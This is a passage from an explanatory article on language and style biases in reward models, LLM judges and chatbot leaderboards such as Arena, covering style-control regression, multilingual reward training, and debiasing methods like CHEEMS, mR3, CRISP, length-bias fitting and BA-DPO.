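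Ryan and colleagues also ranked the countries by how predictable each answer was to the language models. The ranking from Starling, the policy trained on these scores, was close to those of the other Mistral-based models and correlated poorly with its reward model's ranking.

This is compatible with the formula for the best policy, in which every difference in reward changes the probabilities, because the formula describes training that has finished on every possible prompt. In practice, the reward model scores only the policy's answers to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for opinions about countries, as Ryan and colleagues suggest, the preference has little chance to affect the policy. Length and layout are present in almost every answer, so a bias towards a style feature should spread more easily than a bias about a rare topic.

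However, predictability is an imperfect measure of a model's opinions, and this result comes from one reward model from 2023. A developer who did train on many questions about countries might get a different result.

### Rewarding reasoning in English

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may do so in a language other than the user's. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, tested what happens when training rewards one language over another. They trained nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, with up to eight billion parameters, on logic and maths puzzles in 11 languages.

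The study used GRPO, a training method that has the model write several solutions to each problem (eight in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A program checked the answers, so the study involved no reward model. Only correct answers earned points. Each earned 1 point, plus half a point for following the required format and another half for reasoning in the rewarded language, which was English in some runs and the problem's language in others.

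With this design, a wrong answer in the favoured language can never outscore a correct one in another language. A reward model can score the wrong answer higher, because its bias towards a language or style can outweigh the penalty for a mistake.

A reward for correctness alone can also push a model towards English, even when the evaluator treats all languages alike. Suppose a model solves a Telugu problem 50% of the time when it reasons in English and 40% of the time when it reasons in Telugu. At one point per correct answer, English reasoning earns 0.5 points on average and Telugu reasoning 0.4. Adding a half-point bonus for correct answers reasoned in Telugu raises the Telugu average to 0.6, so reasoning in Telugu now earns more. Dobler and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning drifted towards a model's dominant pretraining language, often English.

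On the languages used in training, models given a bonus for reasoning in English did so 90.7% of the time, and models given a bonus for reasoning in the problem's language did so 94.9% of the time. English reasoning gave better results, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the model. The difference was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

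Whether a few points of accuracy justify reasoning in English depends on the user. A student who reads only Bengali cannot check a solution worked out in English, or learn from it. Yet models lose the most accuracy when they reason in languages like Bengali. The average loss was smaller than in earlier studies, some of which found losses of ten points or more, so sustained training in a language seems to recover part of the difference.

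These averages leave out some difficult cases. Rewarding a model for reasoning in a language is useless if it never does so, so Dobler and colleagues tested the native-language reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial reasoning was in that language. For SmolLM3 and most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, only Chinese met this threshold. Results also varied between models. After training on Bengali problems, Gemma 3 4B got much worse at easy maths when rewarded for reasoning in Bengali, but improved when rewarded for reasoning in English.

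The language of the training problems had an effect separate from the language of the reasoning. Even when rewarded for reasoning in English, the post-trained Qwen3 4B lost an average of 15.7 points on hard maths in the language it was trained on and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English problems mostly avoided these losses. The researchers ran each setting only once and did not use a KL penalty; adding one might have reduced the losses.

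### Adjusting a ranking for style

Leaderboards can also reward style. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users vote between pairs of answers. Like reward model training, Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn comparisons into scores, but it gives each language model one score instead of scoring individual responses.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds terms for style to the regression:

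P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and each z is the difference between their answers in one feature: length, headings, bold type or lists. The regression estimates the model scores and the γ coefficients together from the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the model scores, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

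LMSYS divided each difference between two answers by their combined total, then normalised the result. Before normalisation, the length difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that tend to contain them.

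Small coefficients can still change a ranking when models are close. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, a lead of 0.20, and its answers are typically longer by one unit of the normalised measure. Style control attributes 0.249 of A's advantage to length, so B comes out ahead by about 0.05. These were some of the changes in the overall ranking:

| | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
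|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place. The large moves further down the ranking are partly due to close scores, since several models shared sixth place before the adjustment.

AlpacaEval makes a similar correction for length, but its votes come from a judge model that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. According to LMSYS, it measures the difference in length as

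tanh((length A − length B) / σ),

where σ is here the standard deviation of the differences. A lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three as 0.995, so beyond a certain point extra length hardly matters. Unlike the Arena measure, this one treats a difference of 20 tokens the same way for short and long answers.

AlpacaEval's correction is meant to remove a judge model's bias, while Arena's adjusts for a preference for longer answers among the people whose preferences the site sets out to measure. Some of those users do want longer answers, so Arena's adjusted ranking is not simply a more accurate version of the original.

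### What style control leaves in

A correction based on past votes cannot fully separate style from quality. If model A's answers were always exactly twice as long as model B's, we could not tell from the votes whether A won because of length or content. The length coefficient therefore depends heavily on prompts where the difference in length is unusual, and the content of the answers to those prompts may be unusual too.

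Refusals are a likely example. They tend to be short, and LMArena's voters tend to dislike them. When one model refuses and the other answers in full, the longer response usually wins, and the regression can attribute the win to length. This would make the length coefficient too large and penalise wordy models too heavily. LMSYS also notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. LMSYS proposed randomised experiments to measure the effect of style more directly.

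Style control also adjusts only for the features it includes. Arena later tried adding the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, as classified by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for these features lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. Tone, like length, is hard to separate from content. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

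None of these terms covers jargon, confident wording, dialect or the language of the answer. The regression also estimates one average effect for each feature, although a list may help in a recipe and be out of place in a message of condolence. This mattered in August 2025, when Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

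Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists the style-controlled version as the default for text in October 2026. Since May 2026, Arena has used the same kind of regression term to correct two more biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. One favours the answer on the left, and the other favours a model from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. LMArena has released its ranking code, including the part that handles style. Scale AI examines how style control affects its own leaderboard in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

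Publishing both versions gives readers only a limited choice. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a ranking depends largely on whose data goes into it and how the operator combines the results, while its users may have quite different needs. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients who speak Yoruba would learn little from either version if most of the votes came from English conversations.

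### From rankings back to training

Rankings can influence training in turn. In April 2025, Arena stated that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick on its site was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model's ranking also fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis. The drop is consistent with a model tuned to voters' taste in style, but it doesn't show how Meta trained the model.

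*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers privately tested models on Arena and published only selected scores, and that makers of proprietary models got more of the site's data than makers of open ones. That data can help a developer tailor a model to Arena's voters.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows every developer to test several unreleased versions, and Arena gives developers conversation data to help them improve their models. Arena marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes reduce the advantage of picking a version that scored well by luck, but not the advantage of picking the version whose style voters like best. If developers care mainly about the style-controlled ranking, they should gain less from extra length and formatting, but they would still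 have a reason to cater to any voter preference that style control doesn't adjust for.

### Does writing become more uniform?

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference training favours the values and language of the dominant social groups that build the models. Annotators from other cultures have a reason to choose what they think a Western employer wants. If many people use these models, everyday language may drift towards the models' style, and other ways of writing may come to seem less acceptable. The paper does not measure these effects.

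Training can reduce variety within one model. In the earlier illustration with a 52.4% preference for one of two styles, two of the policy's answers have the same style 50% of the time before training. After training, this rises to 60% at β = 0.1 and 77% at β = 0.05. Real policies trained with some evaluators, but not all, have shown related changes, such as heavier use of bold type and lists.

Different models will become more alike only if their evaluators share preferences, and there is some evidence that they do. All 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects* preferred mainstream English replies on the translated benchmark. Three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied were trained on preferences from GPT-4, and two of those three used the same dataset. However, reward models have differed in their preferences for emojis, links and even length. Common sources make it plausible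 that models will converge, but they don't show how far models already have.

The evidence on values is more limited. Ryan and colleagues measured which country's answers a model resembled most, not the range of opinions it can express. A model can move closer to average American opinion without becoming less varied, because Americans disagree with each other.

The effect on people's own writing is the least certain part of the argument. The spread of "delves" in biomedical abstracts suggests that chatbot vocabulary has reached published text, but word counts don't show whether researchers picked up the word themselves or pasted in a chatbot's sentence. A better test would compare what the same people write without AI help before and after months of using a chatbot.

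## Training evaluators on more languages and more kinds of annotator

A developer who wants a fairer evaluator can change the preference labels, the training examples, the judging procedure or the training loss. New labels are usually the most expensive option, but they add judgments from people the original data left out.

### Chinese prompts and Chinese annotators

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built preference data for Chinese. Their test set, CheemsBench, has 2,492 Chinese prompts with five responses each, and their training set, CheemsPreference, has 27,861 prompts. A team of 29 full-time annotators compared responses three at a time. When their choices formed a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A), an algorithm treated those responses as equally good.

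The annotators' share of the training data comes to 37,618 pairs. GPT-4o labelled several times as many, but contradicted itself more often than the annotators did. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's. They also balanced the GPT-4o pairs for length, much as Hou and colleagues did with theirs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of reward models trained from Qwen2.5 72B on different versions of the data:

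| Training labels | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user prompts | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | 79.0 | 76.8 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 83.7 | 82.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced | 83.7 | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| Human | 85.2 | 82.3 | 89.7 |
| Human plus filtered and balanced GPT-4o | 85.7 | 83.2 | 91.9 |

The best public reward model scored only 75.4% and 74.8% on the two Chinese parts, despite reaching 93.8% on RewardBench. Chinese text alone doesn't explain the improvement, because with the same base model, training on the best existing Chinese dataset gave lower scores (72.8% and 68.2%) than training on the English dataset UltraFeedback (76.8% and 74.8%). Careful human labels seem to have mattered more than the language of the preference pairs.

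Some of the gain may reflect agreement with one team's preferences, because the training and test labels came from the same annotation process. Under its guidelines, annotators were to favour answers that "adhere to core socialist values" and give the lowest possible score to replies in a language other than Chinese. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to prefer Chinese.

GPT-4o and the annotators both tended to choose the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the annotators tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. In the training data, GPT-4o's preferred responses were 16% longer than the rejected ones on average, and the annotators' were 2% longer. In the test set, the preferred responses were 2% to 4% shorter. Once the human-trained filter was in place, balancing for length added at most half a point on the Chinese tests,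 so the filter may already have removed most of GPT-4o's excess preference for length.

### Training judges in many languages

Few developers can hire a team like this for every language, so many of them translate or generate their training examples. For example, *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that M-Prometheus, one of the judges in the 15-language exam test, was trained on 480,000 examples in six languages, translated from the training data of the English judge Prometheus.

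The seven-billion-parameter M-Prometheus scored 77.5% on M-RewardBench and 69.7% on MM-Eval, compared with 67.3% and 60.9% for Prometheus 2. It also gained almost five points in English. The translated data may not account for all of the improvement, because Qwen2.5 14B, a general model without special training as a judge, scored 77.2% and 78.0% on the two multilingual tests, close to the 79.5% and 77.3% of the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus. On a set of Indonesian preferences, the larger M-Prometheus scored 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

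Anugraha and colleagues trained their own judges, called mR3, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They started with over three million examples from public datasets, and had GPT-4.1 write a rubric where there was none. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then wrote a chain of reasoning and a verdict for each example in three ways:

- with the rubric and the reasoning in English,
- with the rubric in the language of the text and the reasoning in English,
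- with both in the language of the text.

The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They discarded examples that a smaller model got right in all five attempts, and trained Qwen3 models on a selection of the rest, ordered from easiest to hardest.

Judges were most accurate when they worked entirely in English, and only slightly less accurate when just the rubric was translated. Judges that also reasoned in the language of the text were the least accurate, but they gained the most from training and then did better than untrained models working entirely in English. A developer who only needs a score therefore has a reason to keep the reasoning in English, while a teacher who wants to check why an essay lost marks may accept slightly lower accuracy for an explanation they can read.

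Training helped small models most. On M-RewardBench, it raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 84.5% to 87.6% and the 14-billion-parameter version from 88.5% to 89.2%. R3, an earlier judge trained only on English examples, scored 84.6% at four billion parameters, almost the same as Qwen3 before this training. However, R3 had at most 14,000 examples, so the amount of data could explain some of the difference.

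Part of the evidence for low-resource languages comes from 20 native speakers, who rated the judges' reasoning in 12 languages on a scale from 1 to 3. Some of these languages were absent from mR3's training data. When it reasoned in the raters' languages, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the untrained Qwen3. There were fewer than two raters per language on average, so the scores for any one language may reflect a rater's taste rather than a property of the language, but the overall difference is large.

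The selection of examples may still work against these languages. If GPT-OSS-120B reasons badly in a language, it fails on more of the examples, and the rule requiring three correct verdicts removes them. The remaining examples are likely to be those the larger model already handled well.

Anugraha and colleagues also used mR3 to train a policy and compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4.1 Mini. The policy's win rate rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English and from 39.1% to 45.2% across all 23 languages tested, so the gap between English and the overall average grew from 10.0 to 12.1 points. GPT-4.1 Mini was also the judge, so its own preferences could have affected these results.

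### Rewarding culturally appropriate answers

An evaluator can read a language well and still misjudge how people behave where it is spoken. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to address this problem. They collected about 1,600 social norms from 19 cultures and used language models to turn them into everyday situations that did not state the norm. In one, a colleague in Germany receives a farewell gift. The norm is to open it in front of the group, so advice to thank everyone warmly and open it later is polite but wrong.

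Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the hidden norm and had it grade candidate answers from 1 to 5. They turned the grades into preference pairs and used them to train two small reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then had each model pick the best of 16 answers to new questions. On their own test, the larger model's choices averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for random choices and 3.83 for the best general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

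That test used the same grader as the training data, so the results on CultureForest, a separate benchmark, are more convincing. There, the larger CRISP model's choices scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choices. All seven general reward models did slightly worse than random.

A test with three versions of each answer, all similar in length, style and fluency, suggests why. One version followed the norm, another was sensible but left out the decisive action, and the third was polite but broke the norm. General reward models could often tell the first version from the second, but had more trouble with the third.

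Using CRISP as a training signal also improved the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 56.2 to 57.6 on CultureForest, but the eight-billion-parameter model stayed at 60.1. Training the smaller model with a general reward model raised its score on the CRISP test but cut its CultureForest score to 24.0.

All of this measures agreement with a written norm, but people within a culture disagree about such norms. For example, a German who prefers to open the gift at home might get a lower score for saying so.

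### Using disagreement between languages

A user who cannot retrain a judge can still change how it reaches a verdict. *When Languages Disagree* reports that asking the judge in several languages and taking the majority verdict has mixed results as a remedy for unstable judgements, and it proposes a second look instead.

The judge translates an item into four randomly chosen languages and gives a verdict with reasons in each. The agreement score is the share of language pairs with the same verdict. The method requires a score of at least 0.8, so all four verdicts must match. If one differs, only three of the six pairs agree, and the score is 0.5. The judge then receives all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds.

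Each item was a question with a proposed answer, which was correct half of the time. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 7B, in percent:

| | Original judge | Vote across languages | Second look in one language | Second look across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 58.6 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
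| Belebele (reading) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Voting across languages helped slightly on three datasets but reduced accuracy to chance on XCOPA and Wino-X. A majority vote is more accurate than a single verdict when each verdict is right more than half of the time and their errors are independent, so at least one of these conditions must have failed on those two datasets. For example, if a judge misunderstands the same sentence in most languages, the vote will be wrong even if the judge understands the sentence in one of them.

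The second look includes the reasons as well as the verdicts, so one good argument can overturn a majority. Part of the gain comes from reconsidering, since a second look in one language also helped. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved by two to three points, and on XCOPA the gains were larger in low- and mid-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

The claim that different languages contain complementary knowledge is less well supported than these results. It is based on a count of how often the judge reached the right verdict in at least one language, which rose as languages were added. But when the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", one of them must be right whenever two languages disagree, so the count would rise even if the judge were guessing in the extra languages.

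Agreement is also an imperfect target, because after three rounds the judge became less accurate even as its consistency kept rising. The items had definite answers and were presented in one language at a time, so the experiments did not test whether the judge favours English. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each verdict.

### Fitting the length bias

Corrections for style usually change the training loss. Early corrections for length assumed that each extra word adds the same amount to the score, which fits poorly with annotators who like somewhat longer answers but not much longer ones. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a small network to learn how the score varies with length.

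They first train an ordinary reward model, length bias included. The small network then receives only the length of each response and learns a function f(length) that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, the reward model minimises

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation between r(x, y) and f(length of y)|.

The first term keeps the reward in agreement with the labels, and the second removes the part of it that length can predict. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that f tracks the bias as it changes. In the fitted curve, the reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

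The preferred response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. A standard reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B was right on 80.7% of those pairs and on 56.9% of the pairs where the preferred response was shorter. The correction lowered the first figure to 73.6% and raised the second to 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the pairs with a shorter preferred response rose from 47.6% to 66.4%.

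Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel preference pairs and trained policies on them. With Qwen, the correction cut the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

Still, zero correlation with length is probably the wrong target. An evaluator that agreed with every label would choose the longer response 58% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

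### A bias term for each annotator

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, put the annotator into the model of the labels. A developer declares a feature, such as list formatting, and sets δ to 1 for a response that has it and 0 for one that does not. The probability that annotator k prefers A to B becomes

P_k(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + θ_k · (δ_A − δ_B)).

θ_k measures how much annotator k favours the feature regardless of quality. Training estimates it together with the policy, using the implicit reward β · log(π/π₀) for r. If both responses are lists, or neither is, the new term is zero and the pair counts as usual.

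In the earlier example, 65 of 100 annotators chose the list over the paragraph with the same content. If every θ is 0.62, then at the start of training, when the policy equals its starting model, each vote for the list has a weight of σ(−0.62), or 0.35, and each vote for the paragraph has a weight of σ(0.62), or 0.65. The 65 votes for the list have a total weight of 22.75, as do the 35 votes for the paragraph, so the policy does not move towards either.

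But the votes fit equally well if every θ is zero and the list really is 0.62 better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. Adding any constant c to the reward of responses with the feature, and subtracting c from every θ, leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Preference data can show that one annotator likes lists more than another, but not whether their shared taste for lists is an error. By default, the method trains the policy to use the feature about as often as the starting model did. A developer can choose another rate, but has to justify it on grounds other than the preference data.

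The first test used simulated annotators who favoured responses signed with certain first names. In a small Qwen model, ordinary training on preference pairs raised the probability of a woman's name from about 0.50 to 0.96. With the bias terms, the probability ended at about 0.55. Across two models and both kinds of name bias, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

The second test used real labels from 227 annotators. Ordinary training made answers 96 tokens longer with the small Qwen model and 68 tokens longer with Llama 3.1 8B. The bias terms removed about half of the increase, though nobody knows whether that is the right amount to remove.

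A single bias term shared by all annotators worked almost as well as a separate term for each. The separate terms closely recovered the simulated annotators' individual biases, which could help a developer find unusual annotators. But the policy has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so only the shared part of the bias can affect what it writes.

### Why correcting length leaves other features

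The real labels favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length. A length penalty doesn't change the votes for Markdown, and when length can no longer explain a vote, training can attribute it to a feature that often accompanies long answers. When LMSYS left length out of the Arena regression, votes were attributed to lists in the same way.

Ferrara and colleagues observed this with R-DPO, a method that penalises length. At its published strength, it shortened answers to an average of 138 tokens, but 70% of them used Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary training. They cite Lamparth and colleagues (2026), who call this pattern bias substitution. The bias terms have the same limitation. When the researchers declared only one of the two simulated name biases, the other stayed in the policy and the declared one was only partly removed.

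Language variety has not been tested, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest it as a next step. Ordinary preference data would be of little use because the two responses in a pair nearly always share a language, so δ_A − δ_B is zero and the votes contain no information about a preference for English. Annotators who read both languages would have to compare pairs whose responses are in different languages. A preference that comes from the base model would not appear in their votes, and under the default setting the policy would keep it.

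### What each method optimises

The methods have different targets, so their gains are not comparable, and each can leave a different bias in place:

| Method | Target | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheems | Agreement with Chinese annotators | Tastes shared by those annotators |
| M-Prometheus | Agreement with translated training examples | Preferences in the original English examples |
| mR3 | Correct verdicts and reasoning from a larger model | Weaknesses of the larger model |
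| CRISP | Grades based on written norms | Disagreement within a culture |
| Second look across languages | Agreement between languages | Mistakes made in every language |
| Length-bias fitting | Agreement with labels, no correlation with length | Every other style feature |
| BA-DPO | Agreement with labels after a bias term | Undeclared features |

Like the last two, the counterfactual training pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues correct only for features a developer has thought of.

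None of these targets includes removing a preference for one language over another. Both responses in each M-RewardBench pair are in the same language, so higher accuracy there doesn't show that the preference is gone. M-Prometheus is more accurate outside English than its predecessor, but in the exam test it almost always leaned towards answers in the question's language when the question wasn't in English.

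Similar accuracy scores can also hide differences in style preference. Anugraha and colleagues found that two judges Nvidia had trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, one on the English labels and one on the multilingual labels, scored less than one point apart on M-RewardBench. Reward models trained on the same two sets of labels differed by about nine points on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

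### Checks for users of an evaluator

Someone choosing an evaluator for Swahili, say, can test for a language preference with equivalent answers. Bilingual speakers write half of the answers in Swahili and half in English, then translate each into the other language. Otherwise all the Swahili answers would be translations, and a taste for or against translated text would look like a preference about Swahili.

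The user should give a judge each pair of responses in both orders, with the question in each language, and with and without the option of a tie. Repeating some comparisons exactly shows how many verdicts change by chance. For a reward model, the user scores both responses to each prompt and averages the differences across prompts.

Small samples are a problem here because ties don't show the direction of a preference. Among 100 decided pairs, a 60–40 split is two standard errors from an even split. A 55–45 percent split is equally clear only with about 400 decided pairs. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer are also necessary, since they show whether a preference is strong enough to make the evaluator choose the wrong answer.

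To test for style bias, the user can make paired rewrites like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues and compare the evaluator's choices with those of intended readers. The test should include features that nobody tried to correct. If a developer has reduced the preference for length, the user should also test for Markdown, jargon and confident wording, and check that the evaluator still prefers a long answer when the short one omits something important. CRISP's three-way comparison adapts well to other subjects. A medical version could compare correct advice, vague advice, and fluent but wrong advice.

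For a dialect, its speakers should write the rewrites, and the test should include random spelling errors as a control.

Ratings by native speakers are the slowest check and the hardest to replace. Wen and colleagues had 26 reward models each choose the best of 32 responses, and people rated the chosen responses. The models' CheemsBench scores predicted those ratings better when the benchmark used human labels than when it used GPT-4o's labels for the same prompts. Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and each language should have several raters, with a record of who they are, as the checklist for multilingual judges recommends.

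Even good raters can share a bias with the evaluator, as people and models did with emails in non-native Japanese. It therefore helps to have someone check the facts separately and to ask a few readers to use the answer, for example by following a recipe or filling in a form.
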